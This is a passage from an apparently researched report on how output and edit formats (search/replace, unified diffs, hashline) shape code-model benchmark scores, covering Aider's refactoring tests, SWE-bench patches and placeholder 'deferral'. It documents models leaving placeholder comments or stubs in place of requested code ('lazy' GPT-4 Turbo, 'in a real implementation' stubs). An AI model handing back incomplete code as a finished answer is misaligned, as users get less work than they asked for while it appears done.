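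Many translations still failed after the best extraction, most of them at compilation. Kowalczuk and colleagues infer from this that the weaker models have a poor command of the target language. The results by language support this inference. When Phi-3-mini translated Go programs, 98% of its Rust versions failed to compile, compared with 10% of its Python versions. Leftover prose would break a program in either language, so most of the Rust failures are probably real coding errors.

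Kowalczuk and colleagues developed the Flexible Extraction rules by studying the outputs of the models in their study, so the method still needs to be tested on other models. They also ran each task only once, with some randomness in the generation, so differences of a point or less between the methods' scores on a single model may not matter, but the 33-point gap for Codestral does. By comparison, Codestral's score rose by 14 points when the researchers showed it its error messages and let it try again.

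### What changed after 2024

Extraction became more tolerant with *TREAT* (2025), an evaluation framework for code models. *TREAT* asks for translations in a fenced block and takes the code directly if the reply contains exactly one such block. Otherwise, a second language model finds the intended program. The second model can handle replies that no fixed rule anticipated, but it may also correct the code while copying it, which would raise the score.

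The journal version of the 2024 study, Macedo, Tian and colleagues' *Output Format Biases in the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (revised October 2025), adds five closed-source models and reports that their output formats also vary. It also covers measures such as BLEU, which compare the text of a translation with a reference answer instead of running it. Format affects these scores too, because the measures treat any explanation in the output as part of the translation. Macedo and colleagues' *CodeTransEngine*, a software package for building translation systems, lists output control as a challenge, alongside prompt design and checking test cases.

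The models in the 2026 comparison were no more uniform in their output format than those in the original study. All eight were told to return only code in a fenced block, but most still added other text at least some of the time. Codestral, the most capable, was among those that did so most often, and more than half of its correct translations came with natural-language text. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so they are not much newer than those in the original study, which all came out in 2023. The comparison shows that better extraction can recover these models' programs, but not whether models released since then follow format instructions more reliably.

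## Code left out of long edits and whole programs

Better extraction recovered many programs in the translation studies because the replies contained the code. In late 2023, however, users of GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, complained of replies that replaced part of the code with a comment such as "…add logic here…".

Matsakis (2023), in *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?*, describes a startup founder who asked ChatGPT for about 50 lines of code and got a few examples to use as a template. The Daily Dot quoted a user who begged the model to "write the code in full, don't leave comments for me to fill in". People called this laziness, and OpenAI adopted the word. Griffin (2023) reported in *ChatGPT users complain the AI is getting lazy and sassy* that the company said it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the behaviour was unintentional. Two OpenAI employees attributed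 at least some of the problems to a known software bug, according to Matsakis. These reports did not show how often the model left code out.

### A test for missing code

Aider is an open-source command-line tool for editing code by chatting with a language model. The model writes its changes in a fixed notation, called an edit format, and Aider applies them to the user's files. Aider's developer, Paul Gauthier, had already tested models on 133 short Python exercises from Exercism, a website for practising programming. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* explains that a model can fail an exercise by writing the wrong code or by formatting the edit incorrectly.

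GPT-4 Turbo usually left code out of only two or three of these exercises, the ones with the most code. Gauthier therefore built a harder test, which he describes in Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*. He searched nine popular Python projects for long methods (functions that belong to a class) and turned 89 of them into refactoring tasks, in which the model reorganises code without changing what it does. The model has to move each method out of its class and make it a standalone function with the same name. In one task, it has to move `_set_csrf_cookie` out of the class `CsrfViewMiddleware` and update any calls to the method.

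Gauthier chose methods that do not depend on the rest of their class, so the task is close to cut and paste. Because the prompt contains the complete code, an omission is weak evidence that the model could not have written the missing code.

To detect omissions, the test uses Python's syntax tree, which represents each part of a program, such as a name, an operator or a function call, as a node. Comments have no nodes. The test makes four checks:

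1. The edited file is valid Python.
2. The function now exists outside the class.
3. It has about as many nodes as the original method.
4. The class is still there and is smaller by about that number of nodes.

If a comment replaces half of the method, the file may still be valid Python, but the function has too few nodes. If a comment replaces the whole body, the file usually fails the first check, because Python does not accept a function that contains only a comment. The node count also detects code that the model drops without leaving a comment.

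Gauthier says this is "not a rigorous test" of the refactoring. The test never runs the code. A model could replace a plus with a minus without changing the number of nodes, and none of the four checks detects outdated calls elsewhere in the file. A pass means the model moved roughly the right amount of code to the right place.

### Search/replace blocks and unified diffs

Aider originally had GPT-4 Turbo write its edits as search/replace blocks. Each block quotes some lines from the file and gives the lines that should replace them. This invented example corrects the wrong `incr_list` solution from the first section:

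```text
lists.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    return l + [1]
=======
    return [i + 1 for i in l]
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

The new format was based on unified diffs, the notation in which the version-control program Git displays changes. A minus marks a line to remove, a plus marks a line to add, and a space marks a line that stays:

```diff
--- lists.py
+++ lists.py
@@ ... @@
 def incr_list(l: list):
-    return l + [1]
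+    return [i + 1 for i in l]
```

An ordinary unified diff has line numbers between the `@@` signs. Gauthier removed them because GPT-4 handled line numbers badly. Aider instead searches the file for the diff lines marked with a space or a minus and replaces them with those marked with a space or a plus. Aider therefore performs the same operation for both formats.

In either format, the model has to write out a long method twice, once to remove it from the class and once to add it elsewhere. A placeholder comment in the first copy will normally match nothing in the file, so Aider cannot apply the edit. If the comment is in the second copy, Aider can apply the edit, but the code that the comment replaced is lost.

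### What the change of format achieved

GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 20% with search/replace blocks to 61% with unified diffs. The number of tasks with "lazy comments", Aider's term for comments in place of code, fell from 12 to 4.

The drop in lazy comments cannot explain most of the increase in score. The percentages correspond to 18 and 54 of the 89 tasks, so 36 more tasks passed, but only 8 fewer had lazy comments. Even if all 12 tasks that originally had lazy comments became passes, at least 24 of the new passes would have another cause.

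Some of that gap could still be omitted code. The count of lazy comments seems to rely on new comments that contain an ellipsis, so it would miss code that disappeared without one. The other likely explanation is that Aider could not apply many of the search/replace edits, or applied them in the wrong place. Gauthier does not break down the failures, so the size of each effect is unknown.

Results from the older GPT-4 of June 2023 also suggest that the format has a wider effect. The model's score rose from 26% to 59% even though 28% of the files were too long for it to process, so it passed about 82% of the tasks it could attempt.

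Gauthier suggests that a diff encourages the model to write all the code because it seems more like data for a program than a message to a person. This is plausible, since leaving out unchanged code often helps a human reader. According to Aider's *Release history*, a later version even tells models to omit unchanged code when answering questions in "ask" mode. But the test doesn't show that this explanation is correct, because the two formats also differed in notation, instructions and how Aider processed the edits.

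Gauthier also tried popular remedies, such as telling the model that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000. A prompt that combined these appeals lowered the score with both formats.

### Flexible patching

GPT-4 Turbo often made mistakes in its diffs. It skipped comments and blank lines, left out plus signs, or removed the indentation from a whole block. If a diff omits a comment that is in the file, an exact search finds no match, even though a person could easily see where the change belongs.

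Aider handles such mistakes with flexible patching, a series of increasingly tolerant ways to apply an edit. It looks for new lines that the model left unmarked, allows for a uniform change in indentation, and varies how much of the surrounding code has to match. It can also split a large edit into smaller overlapping ones and apply each separately.

Aider reports that disabling flexible patching caused nine times as many editing errors. That experiment used the Exercism exercises, so it does not show how many of the 89 refactoring tasks depended on flexible patching. Nine times as many errors also does not mean nine times as many failed tasks, because Aider prompts the model for a corrected diff when an edit fails. Some of those retries succeed, though they take extra time and tokens.

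Another experiment removed the instruction to rewrite whole functions or other large blocks rather than individual lines, and editing errors rose by 30 to 50%. Whole blocks are easier to write correctly and less likely to match an unrelated part of the file.

### Later models on the refactoring test

In January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a version of GPT-4 Turbo meant to reduce "laziness". Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that the new version scored lower than the November version with unified diffs and higher with search/replace blocks. The results below are selected from Gauthier's *Refactoring leaderboard*, which he last updated in April 2025.

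| Model | Tasks completed | Correct edit format | Edit format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 50.6% | 39.3% | Unified diff |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 33.7% | 47.2% | Unified diff |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 34.1% | 30.7% | Unified diff |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 21.4% | 6.8% | Search/replace |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.4% | 7.9% | Search/replace variant |
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 53.9% | Search/replace |
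| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 64.0% | 76.4% | Search/replace |
| o1-preview | 75.3% | 57.3% | Search/replace |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 92.1% | 91.0% | Search/replace |

The November 2023 model scored 61% with unified diffs in the original report but 50.6% on the leaderboard, a difference of nine tasks that Gauthier does not explain. Aider may have changed between the runs, and OpenAI's models could give different answers to identical requests. Small gaps between models on this test are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

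A low score also does not establish that a model left code out. Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* calls the April model the laziest of the GPT-4 Turbo versions based on its 34% score, but that model also often broke the edit format. There is stronger evidence that the January model left code out. It used the correct format on about seven more tasks than the November version but completed 15 fewer, so malformed edits are unlikely to explain the drop. Omitted code may explain it, although the leaderboard does not list lazy comments.

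The problem barely showed up on short exercises. On the older Aider benchmark, the January model scored 66.2% and used the correct format on 97.7% of the exercises. The April model scored 62%, compared with 63 to 66% for the other GPT-4 models.

Several models completed more tasks than they formatted correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 44 tasks but used the correct format on only 7, so at least 37 passed despite a formatting error. Subtracting the format figure from 100% can therefore overstate how many tasks failed because of format.

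### Format measures beside the score

Aider's current main benchmark has 225 of Exercism's hardest exercises, in six programming languages, and gives the model two attempts at each. Aider's documentation describes the pass rates as the key statistics, but the report on each run also gives the number of malformed replies, lazy comments, syntax errors and timeouts. An exercise counts as well-formed only if none of the model's replies to it was malformed.

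These records make changes like GPT-4's in 2023 easier to understand. On Aider's leaderboard, the February 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o passed 27.1% of the exercises and gave malformed replies on 15. The March version followed the edit format less reliably, giving malformed replies on 80 exercises, but it passed 45.3%. The log does not show how many more it would have passed with correctly formatted edits.

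As of May 2025, all but three runs on the leaderboard had no lazy comments. Those three had one, six and eight. The runs with six and eight each used two models, one to plan the change and another to write the edits. Newer models probably omit less code, but these exercises are a weak test of that, because even GPT-4 Turbo rarely left code out of short exercises. The leaderboard for the 89 long refactorings has no models released after 2024.

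By 2026, Aider's public results lagged behind the models it supported. Aider had added support for GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, but according to Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, the top score on Aider's main benchmark in June 2026 was still 88.0%, from the 2025 model GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* takes its data directly from Aider's leaderboard.

Aider's *Edit formats* says unified diffs were mainly a remedy for the GPT-4 Turbo family, and Aider now selects a format to suit each model. The maintainers of SWE-rebench, a benchmark for coding agents, removed the worked examples from their prompts in February 2026 because newer models follow the required formats well without them.

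Models newer than GPT-4 Turbo have also left out code. *Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation* (2025) tested models on adding comments to existing programs. They often left out parts of larger files, and DeepSeek-R1 and Codestral 25.01 omitted whole functions. The researchers measured omissions by comparing the size of the new file with the original, ignoring comments and whitespace. As in Aider's test, the missing code was already in the prompt.

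### Small models and whole programs

Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, asked four open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters to write C++ from software requirements, with no existing code to copy. The requirements came from 166 sections of 11 public documents, which described systems such as a password manager, a web store and a police case-management system.

For each section, the model planned up to five functions. It then wrote them one at a time, returning its reasoning and the code in JSON, a structured data format. Mahmud and colleagues ran every section with a general prompt and with one that asked for secure code, and collected 5,145 functions in total.

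Stubs made up 27.8% of the functions with the general prompt and 28.5% with the secure one. Mahmud and colleagues define stubs more broadly than this report does, counting empty functions, functions that only print something or return a constant, and functions with wording such as "in a real implementation" or "TODO". Empty functions were the largest group, at 18.2% of all functions. Stub rates varied by model, and OpenCoder's reached 49.2% with the secure prompt.

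In one example, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B had to write a function that checks the HTML of a website. Its reasoning described validating the page, scanning it for harmful content and using two libraries, but the function contained only comments and `return true`.

Mahmud and colleagues identified stubs automatically and had two people check 100 functions by hand. The software marked 60 as stubs, while one annotator marked 43 and the other 57, so the software labelled some real implementations as stubs. It also missed a few stubs. The sample contained equal numbers from five categories of function, so the share of stubs in it is not a corrected overall rate.

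When asked again, the models could write something for many of the functions they had first left out or left as stubs. Mahmud and colleagues ran two rounds of repair, in which they sent compiler errors back to the models and repeated the original request for functions that were missing or empty. For three of the models combined, the share of planned functions that were stubs or missing fell from 28.1% to 16.5% with the general prompt and from 29.3% to 18.0% with the secure one.

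The task itself also appears to have been difficult. Only 1 to 22% of the assembled files compiled at first, depending on the model and prompt. Many used data types that the model had not defined. After both repair rounds, more than 80% of the sections still either failed to compile or contained a stub. Mahmud and colleagues did not run functional tests, so even the completed functions may have been wrong.

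It is unclear from the study whether the models failed because they lacked the ability or because of the output format. Every model had to return its code inside JSON, and Mahmud and colleagues did not try a simpler format. The format may have mattered, since GPT models in Aider's 2023 tests wrote worse code when they had to return it through structured function calls. DeepCoder, one of the four models in the study, gave at least one malformed reply in over half of the sections.

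The requirements may also have caused some of the stubs. They were written for people and often left out the data structures and surrounding system that a function needs. A model might leave a function empty because it lacks that information, even if it could write the function from a complete specification. Mahmud and colleagues suspect that asking for a design first would reduce stubs and compilation errors, but they did not test this.

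## Edit formats in coding agents

In Gauthier's refactoring tests, a model had to change one file. A coding agent works on a whole project by running a language model in a loop. The model uses tools to read files, run commands and edit code, and it receives the result of each step before choosing the next. One task can take dozens of edits, and each must be written in an edit format.

An edit consists of new code and a location. Formats differ mainly in how the model specifies the location. It can give line numbers, quote the old code or name a function, or it can rewrite the whole file, which requires no location. The edit tool then tries to make the change and reports success or an error.

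*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found that independently developed agents had converged on exact string replacement, which works like Aider's search/replace blocks. Two exceptions are Aider, which has 13 formats, and OpenCode, which chooses between string replacement and a diff format depending on the model.

### How a correct fix gets lost

In this invented file, `last` should return the last item of a list but returns the first:

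```text
1  def first(items):
2      if not items:
3          return None
4      return items[0]
5
6  def last(items):
7      if not items:
8          return None
9      return items[0]
```

Suppose a model correctly identifies that line 9, in `last`, should be `return items[-1]`. It submits a string replacement that quotes only `return items[0]`, which also occurs on line 4, in `first`. A strict tool rejects the edit as ambiguous, and the model can try again with a longer quotation. A permissive tool replaces the first match and reports success. As a result, `first` returns the last item, `last` is still wrong, and the tests fail as they would if the model had misdiagnosed the bug.

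Quoting all of `last` would make the location unique, but the model would then have to copy four lines exactly. If it writes `if len(items) == 0:` where the file has `if not items:`, the tool finds no match.

With line numbers, the model doesn't have to copy the code it wants to replace, but the numbers go out of date as the file changes. If the model has already added an import at the top of the file, everything below has moved down by one line, and line 9 is now `return None`. Replacing that line leaves the `if` without a body, so Python can no longer parse the file. The original bug is still on line 10, and the tool has again reported success.

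In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) measured these failures with 640 edits to 224 Python files. Each edit had a known correct result. Althoubi altered the files in ways they might change between an agent reading and editing them, such as shifting lines or changing the indentation. After a one-line shift, edits by line number never produced the correct file, and they corrupted 99.1% of the files without an error message. Exact search/replace and unified diffs never changed the wrong place, but they often failed with an error message. Exact search/replace worked on only 17.6% of the altered files.

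Approximate matching raised that figure to 97.7% but misplaced the other 2.3%. It misplaced 39% of edits that had several separate parts. Naming a function was risky even in unaltered files, because two functions sometimes shared a name, and 12.7% of those edits replaced the wrong one. Exact search/replace misplaced 2% of edits when Althoubi let the tool take the first match instead of rejecting ambiguous text. Since Althoubi altered the files on purpose, none of these rates measures how often agents run into the problem.

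An edit can fail because its location is ambiguous, even if the file has not changed. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) generated edits automatically from 97 known solutions, so no programming mistake was possible. Search/replace still failed on 11 of them, each time because the quoted text occurred more than once. Unified diffs reproduced all 97 by using line numbers to identify the right location. A model could have avoided some of the 11 failures by quoting more code, but it would have had more text to copy.

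### Bölük's comparison of three edit tools

A format that combines line numbers with a check on the content would avoid both stale numbers and long quotations. Can Bölük (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, describes one called hashline. Bölük is a security researcher who maintains oh-my-pi, an open-source coding agent. When a model reads a file through hashline, each line starts with its number and a short hash, a code computed from the line's content. The function `last` might look like this (the hashes are invented):

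```text
6:7b|def last(items):
7:d2|    if not items:
8:91|        return None
9:5c|    return items[0]
```

To fix the bug, the model specifies `9:5c` and the replacement line, without having to copy any old code. If an import added since then has moved the code down, line 9 has the hash `91` instead of `5c`, and the tool rejects the edit. The check can miss a change because two lines may have the same short hash.

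In February 2026 Bölük compared hashline on 16 models with two existing tools, ordinary string replacement ("replace") and the diff format of OpenAI's coding agent Codex ("patch"). He created 180 tasks by taking random files from React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces, and planting bugs such as a swapped operator, a flipped true/false value or a missing early return. The model received a plain-English description of the bug and had to repair the file. Bölük ran each task three times, in a fresh session each time, for a total of 540 attempts per combination of model and tool.

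Patch was the worst tool for nearly every model. Hashline matched or beat replace for most of them, and the weakest models gained the most. Grok Code Fast 1, from xAI, succeeded in 6.7% of attempts with patch and 68.3% with hashline, a gain of about 330 successes. Another xAI model, Grok 4 Fast, produced 61% fewer output tokens, which Bölük attributes to fewer retries.

He also reports that 50.7% of Grok 4's patches and 46.2% of GLM-4.7's failed to apply. As with Aider's editing errors, these are not task failure rates, because an agent can retry after a rejected patch.

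Grok Code Fast 1 improved so much partly because patch suited it poorly. Bölük suspects that OpenAI adapts its Codex models to this format, an advantage other models lack. The result is good evidence that a capable model can score as low as 6.7% because of the edit format, but weaker evidence that hashline is better than ordinary string replacement, since the differences between those two were smaller. By Bölük's account, Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.3% with hashline, five points above Google's own best approach.

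Bölük built the winning tool, which is a reason to want an independent evaluation. He judged each repair by comparing the file with the original, before and after automatic formatting, and ran no tests on the repaired code. A correct repair written differently therefore counted as a failure. He accepts this because he thinks most of these bugs have one obvious fix. He also mistakenly credits GPT-4 Turbo with a rise from 26% to 59% that Aider reports for the older GPT-4 of June 2023.

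A small retest did not reproduce the advantage. In *Hashline vs Replace*, the developer nwyin planted similar bugs in Python, TypeScript and Rust projects, with 20 tasks per language and one attempt at each. The table lists the replace score first, then the hashline score.

| Model | Python | TypeScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% / 70% | 80% / 85% | 95% / 90% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90% / 85% | 85% / 85% | 85% / 90% |
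| GPT-4.1 mini | 65% / 50% | 75% / 70% | 45% / 55% |

Hashline was better in three of the nine comparisons and worse in five. Each task is worth five points, so most of the differences are noise, but hashline did worse in Python with all three models. nwyin suggests that Bölük's setup also gave the models feedback on type errors, which could interact with the edit format.

In the retest, 114 replace edits succeeded and 20 failed. About 11 of the failed edits quoted code that was not in the file. About eight included line numbers in the quoted code, which a tool might be able to fix by removing them. Only one had a whitespace error, and nwyin's tolerant matching never made a failing edit succeed. In 2023, GPT-4 Turbo relied much more on this kind of matching in Aider.

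### Writing an edit when the answer is known

Agents have to find a fix as well as express it, so the effect of the edit format is hard to isolate. Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025) isolated it in *Diff-XYZ* by giving a model the old and new code and asking for a diff between the two. They used 1,000 real changes from open-source projects in five languages. Since the prompt contained the new code, a failure is not evidence of whether the model could have found the change itself.

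They report separately how many diffs their software could parse, how many it could apply to the old code, and how many then produced the right file. The first three columns below are for unified diffs, with the format described in the prompt, and the last is for search/replace.

| Model | Parsed | Applied | Right file | Right file, search/replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% | 89% | 85% | 94% |
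| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 84% | 71% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 79% | 76% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 58% | 38% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 99% | 49% | 23% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70% | 19% | 3% | 28% |

(The search/replace prompt also contained an example. Adding one for unified diffs changed these models' scores by five points at most.)

Nearly all of GPT-4o's diffs looked valid, but only 58% applied and 38% produced the right file. In about a fifth of the tasks, the diff applied but the result was wrong, so measuring only the apply rate would miss these failures.

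Search/replace was better for every model in the table. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that it helps because each replacement stands alone, whereas a unified diff also needs consistent line counts and context. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest GPT model they tested, was an exception, getting 50% right with unified diffs and 7% with search/replace.

Training can also make a model more likely to use a particular format. Without a description of unified diffs, GPT-4.1 often answered in V4A, a patch format that OpenAI had trained it to use, and the software could parse only 43% of its replies. Adding the description raised this to 99%.

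Aider drops line numbers from its diffs, but this may not suit every model. GPT-4.1 produced the right file 81% of the time when the diff headers included line numbers and 69% when they didn't, even though the software ignored the numbers wherever it could. Glukhov and colleagues think the numbers may help a model write its changes in order. For Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leaving them out made little difference or helped slightly.

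Diff-XYZ tested models without extended reasoning and gave them one attempt, so agents that can check their work and retry should do better. The benchmark also does not show how many more bugs an agent would fix if its diff score improved.

### Models trained on each format

A prompt can put an unfamiliar format at a disadvantage. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff*, therefore trained the same base models separately on each format. They then ran the edited programs against tests. These are the average pass@1 scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on four Python benchmarks, one of which contributes two scores:

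| What the model writes | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|
| The whole program | 57.07% |
| Unified diff without context lines | 14.07% |
| Unified diff with three context lines | 33.15% |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the source code | 37.66% |
| Rewritten passage, located by the shortest unique quotation | 45.68% |
| Rewritten passage, with at least three context lines | 54.43% |
| Rewritten functions | 57.32% |

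The formats with the highest apply rates had the lowest pass rates. The unified diffs did badly because the tool relied entirely on their line numbers and skipped the usual check of the surrounding code. These diffs almost always applied as a result, but when Cheng and colleagues ran a linter, a program that looks for errors in source code, they found extensive damage in the edited files.

Edits in formats that quote code failed to apply more often, mainly because the model quoted text that occurred more than once. Asking for complete functions reduced the problem and raised the score to match that of writing the whole program. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of this gain to models being more used to writing complete units of code than fragments. On longer programs, rewriting functions also took fewer tokens than rewriting whole files.

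*Diffs vs. Whole Files* (Andrejev, 2026) reports a less favourable result for edits. Andrejev trained two small models to modify apps written in Dart with the Flutter framework. One version of each model wrote the whole file, and the other made as many as 20 search/replace edits in sequence. He tested them on about 1,790 tasks and counted a file as passing if Dart's static analysis, which examines code without running it, accepted the file. A pass therefore does not show that the app worked.

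| | 100M-parameter model | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, whole file | 80.2% | 90.0% |
| Passed, sequence of edits | 34.7% | 50.1% |
| Sequences that ended because an edit did not apply | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| Passed, completed sequences without an ambiguous match | 57.0% | 80.0% |
| Passed, completed sequences with an ambiguous match | 12.3% | 17.5% |

Rejected edits explain little of the 40- to 45-point gap, since most failures came from sequences that finished normally. But Andrejev's tool accepted ambiguous quotations and changed the first match, as the permissive tool did to `first` and `last`. That rule kept the number of rejected edits low and probably damaged many files. Longer sequences have more chances of an ambiguous match, but they are also harder to get right, which may explain some of the difference between the last two rows.

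Andrejev also compared the sequences that finished without ambiguity with whole-file answers to the same tasks. The gap was 24.9 points for the smaller model and 12.4 for Qwen. He calls this larger than the overall gap, but by his figures it is much smaller. The remaining gap probably reflects worse code rather than misplaced edits. The edit versions did best on tasks that needed only a few local changes. Neither model received error messages between edits, and both are tiny by current standards, so the result may not apply to a large agent that can run its code.

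### Do strong models still depend on the format?

The edit format matters less for models that know it. In nwyin's retest, the choice between replace and hashline mattered less than the choice of model, and nwyin concludes that the edit format is no longer the bottleneck for current models. Diff-XYZ is consistent with this for the formats it tested. Claude 4 Sonnet lost 12 points when it used unified diffs instead of search/replace, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lost 45.

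Models can still fail to produce valid edits when the format is unfamiliar. Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a new format that rewrites blocks of code, and gave three larger models a description and one example of it. The larger models could also choose to write the whole program. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced no valid change in 57.9% of cases and GPT-5 in 7.0%, compared with 0.7% for the trained model. Some of the larger models' failed replies repeated the original code, but DeepSeek often wrote an ordinary unified diff, which the tool could not apply.

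Another way to test the dependence is to let a second model make the edit. In *Cascaded Code Editing*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 write a short sketch of each change and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, merge it into the file. With special training for the smaller model, this raised the score on Aider's benchmark by 11.1% compared with DeepSeek-R1 editing alone. Before that training, the 14B model solved only 8.9% of the exercises on its own, so it probably contributed few of the ideas.

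Aider reports a similar result for OpenAI's o3. Working alone, o3 passed 79.6% of the exercises, and its edits were well-formed in 95.1%. When GPT-4.1 wrote the edits, the pass rate was 82.7% and all the edits were well-formed. The difference in passes is seven exercises out of 225, which is suggestive at best. None of these comparisons includes the leading models of late 2026, so they cannot show how much those models' scores still depend on the edit format.

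### Empty and unusable patches on SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, gives a model a real issue from an open-source project. The model submits its whole fix as a diff, which the harness applies before running the project's tests. A patch that can't be applied therefore gets the same score as one that applies but fails the tests.

Early models often wrote patches that could not be applied. *SWE-bench* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that GPT-4 wrote 462 patches when it was shown the files to change. Only 195 (42%) applied, and 121 of those needed an automatic repair first. Without the repair, 16% would have applied. In the same setting, SWE-Llama 13B, a model fine-tuned for the task, wrote 2,125 patches, of which 1,532 (72%) applied.

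Agents have changed where these failures occur. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim et al., 2026) tested models on 102 tasks that involved making existing code run faster or use less memory. In one condition, the model wrote a patch directly, and the paper reports both the share of patches that applied and the share that passed the tests. In the other, an agent edited the files in up to 50 steps, and Git then computed the patch from the changes. Such a patch should nearly always apply, but failed edits use up steps and may leave the final patch incomplete or empty.

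SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* lists empty patches as a separate count in the summary of each run. Patches that do not apply fall under "instances with errors", together with containers that did not start and runs that timed out, and only the log for each task gives the reason. SWE-bench's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the resolution rate as the percentage of submitted tasks that the model resolved, which would leave out any task without a submission.

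The public SWE-bench leaderboard gives the percentage of tasks each entry resolved. This score doesn't show how many patches were empty or failed to apply, but their share cannot exceed the share of unresolved tasks. The default view shows models run in the same environment, mini-SWE-agent, which removes differences between harnesses, though one model may still suit that environment better than another. Vals AI, which runs its own evaluations, also notes that SWE-bench scores reflect the harness as well as the model.

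nilenso's *Reference Tables* give more detailed records for SWE-Bench Pro, a related benchmark, covering 730 tasks for each of two models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 319 tasks and failed to submit a patch for 12, while GPT-5 resolved 265 and submitted no patch for 107. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore resolved 43.7% of all tasks and GPT-5 resolved 36.3%, but the rates were 44.4% and 42.5% among tasks with a submitted patch. Most of GPT-5's deficit thus coincides with missing patches. The tables do not show that the edit format caused them, since agents can also stop because of time, cost or context limits, and the unfinished tasks may have been harder.

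## Why models write "# Your code here"

Problem 79 of HumanEval asks for a function, `decimal_to_binary`, that turns a number into a string of binary digits with the letters `db` at both ends, so that 15 becomes `db1111db`. It is not a hard problem. A sample answer in *ArchCode* (2024), a study of code generation from software requirements, has two lines:

```python
binary = bin(decimal)[2:]
return 'db' + binary + 'db'
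```

Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B (Coder-1.5B from here on) answered this problem with a placeholder until Zhang and colleagues blocked it from starting its answer with one. They also left the placeholder available and added another function above the task. The model wrote code if that function was finished, but copied it if it was a stub.

Zhang and colleagues trace placeholder outputs to an ambiguity in completion prompts. A function signature with a docstring can come from a finished source file, where code follows, or from an exercise skeleton, where a teacher has left the function body for students to write and a placeholder comment or stub follows. Some course software generates these skeletons automatically. By default, nbgrader replaces each marked solution with `# YOUR CODE HERE` and `raise NotImplementedError` (*Customizing how the student version of an assignment looks*). A model that has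 seen both kinds of file in training could reasonably continue the prompt either way, and the surrounding text may determine which continuation it writes.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave 26 open models the HumanEval prompts and varied the text above each prompt. The models always generated the most likely next token. The deferral rate is the share of completions in which the first line of the function body is a placeholder comment (including an empty `#`) or a stub, as detected by a regular expression. The regular expression agreed with the majority of three labellers (one person and two language models) on 209 of the 213 distinct first lines sampled. Three models tended to skip the function body, so most of the comparisons cover the other 23.

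With nothing above the prompt, the deferral rate ranged from 0% for Seed-Coder-8B to 83.5% for GrammarCoder-1.5B, with a median of 12.2%. Coder-1.5B deferred on 36.0% of the tasks. Deferral also occurs outside Python, as CodeGemma-2B opened 66.5% of function bodies in a Java version of HumanEval with a placeholder comment.

### A stub above the task

For the neighbour experiment, Zhang and colleagues wrote three short functions, `count_vowels`, `merge_intervals` and `is_palindrome`, and placed one of them above each task. The neighbour had a signature, a docstring with examples, and one of seven bodies. With docstrings shortened, a prompt might look like this:

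```python
def is_palindrome(text):
    """..."""
    raise NotImplementedError

def decimal_to_binary(decimal):
    """..."""
```

The table gives the median percentage across the 23 models for each body. Each column's median is calculated separately, so the medians may not add up exactly.

| Body of the function above | Deferral rate | Same first line as the function above | A different placeholder or stub |
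|---|---|---|---|
| `# Your code here` and `pass` | 98.4 | 98.4 | 0.0 |
| `# TODO: implement` and `pass` | 98.0 | 98.0 | 0.0 |
| `raise NotImplementedError` | 97.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| `pass` | 96.5 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| `...` | 93.3 | 93.3 | 0.2 |
| No body | 30.7 | – | 30.7 |
| Finished code | 3.0 | – | 3.0 |

A single stub made almost every model defer on almost every task, and adding more neighbours (up to four) made little further difference. Deferral rates rose even in models that hardly ever deferred on the plain prompt, from 0% to 98.2% for Seed-Coder-8B and from 5.5% to 97.6% for Qwen3-14B.

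Models other than GrammarCoder seem to have simply copied the stub. When the stub was `raise NotImplementedError`, the models almost never answered with `# Your code here`, the wording they favour on the plain prompt. They should sometimes have done so if they had only taken the stub as a sign that the file was an exercise. GrammarCoder was the main exception, replacing `...` with `# Your code here` on 57.7% of the tasks.

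When the neighbouring function above the task has only a signature and docstring, the deferral rate is 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as close to the plain-prompt rate, which is true of Coder-1.5B (32.1% against 36.0%). But the median plain-prompt rate over all 23 models is 12.2%, so a neighbour without a body also seems to raise deferral. Two models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and CodeLlama-7B-Python, copied the missing body and left their own functions empty on at least 93% of the tasks.

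### Words at the top of the file

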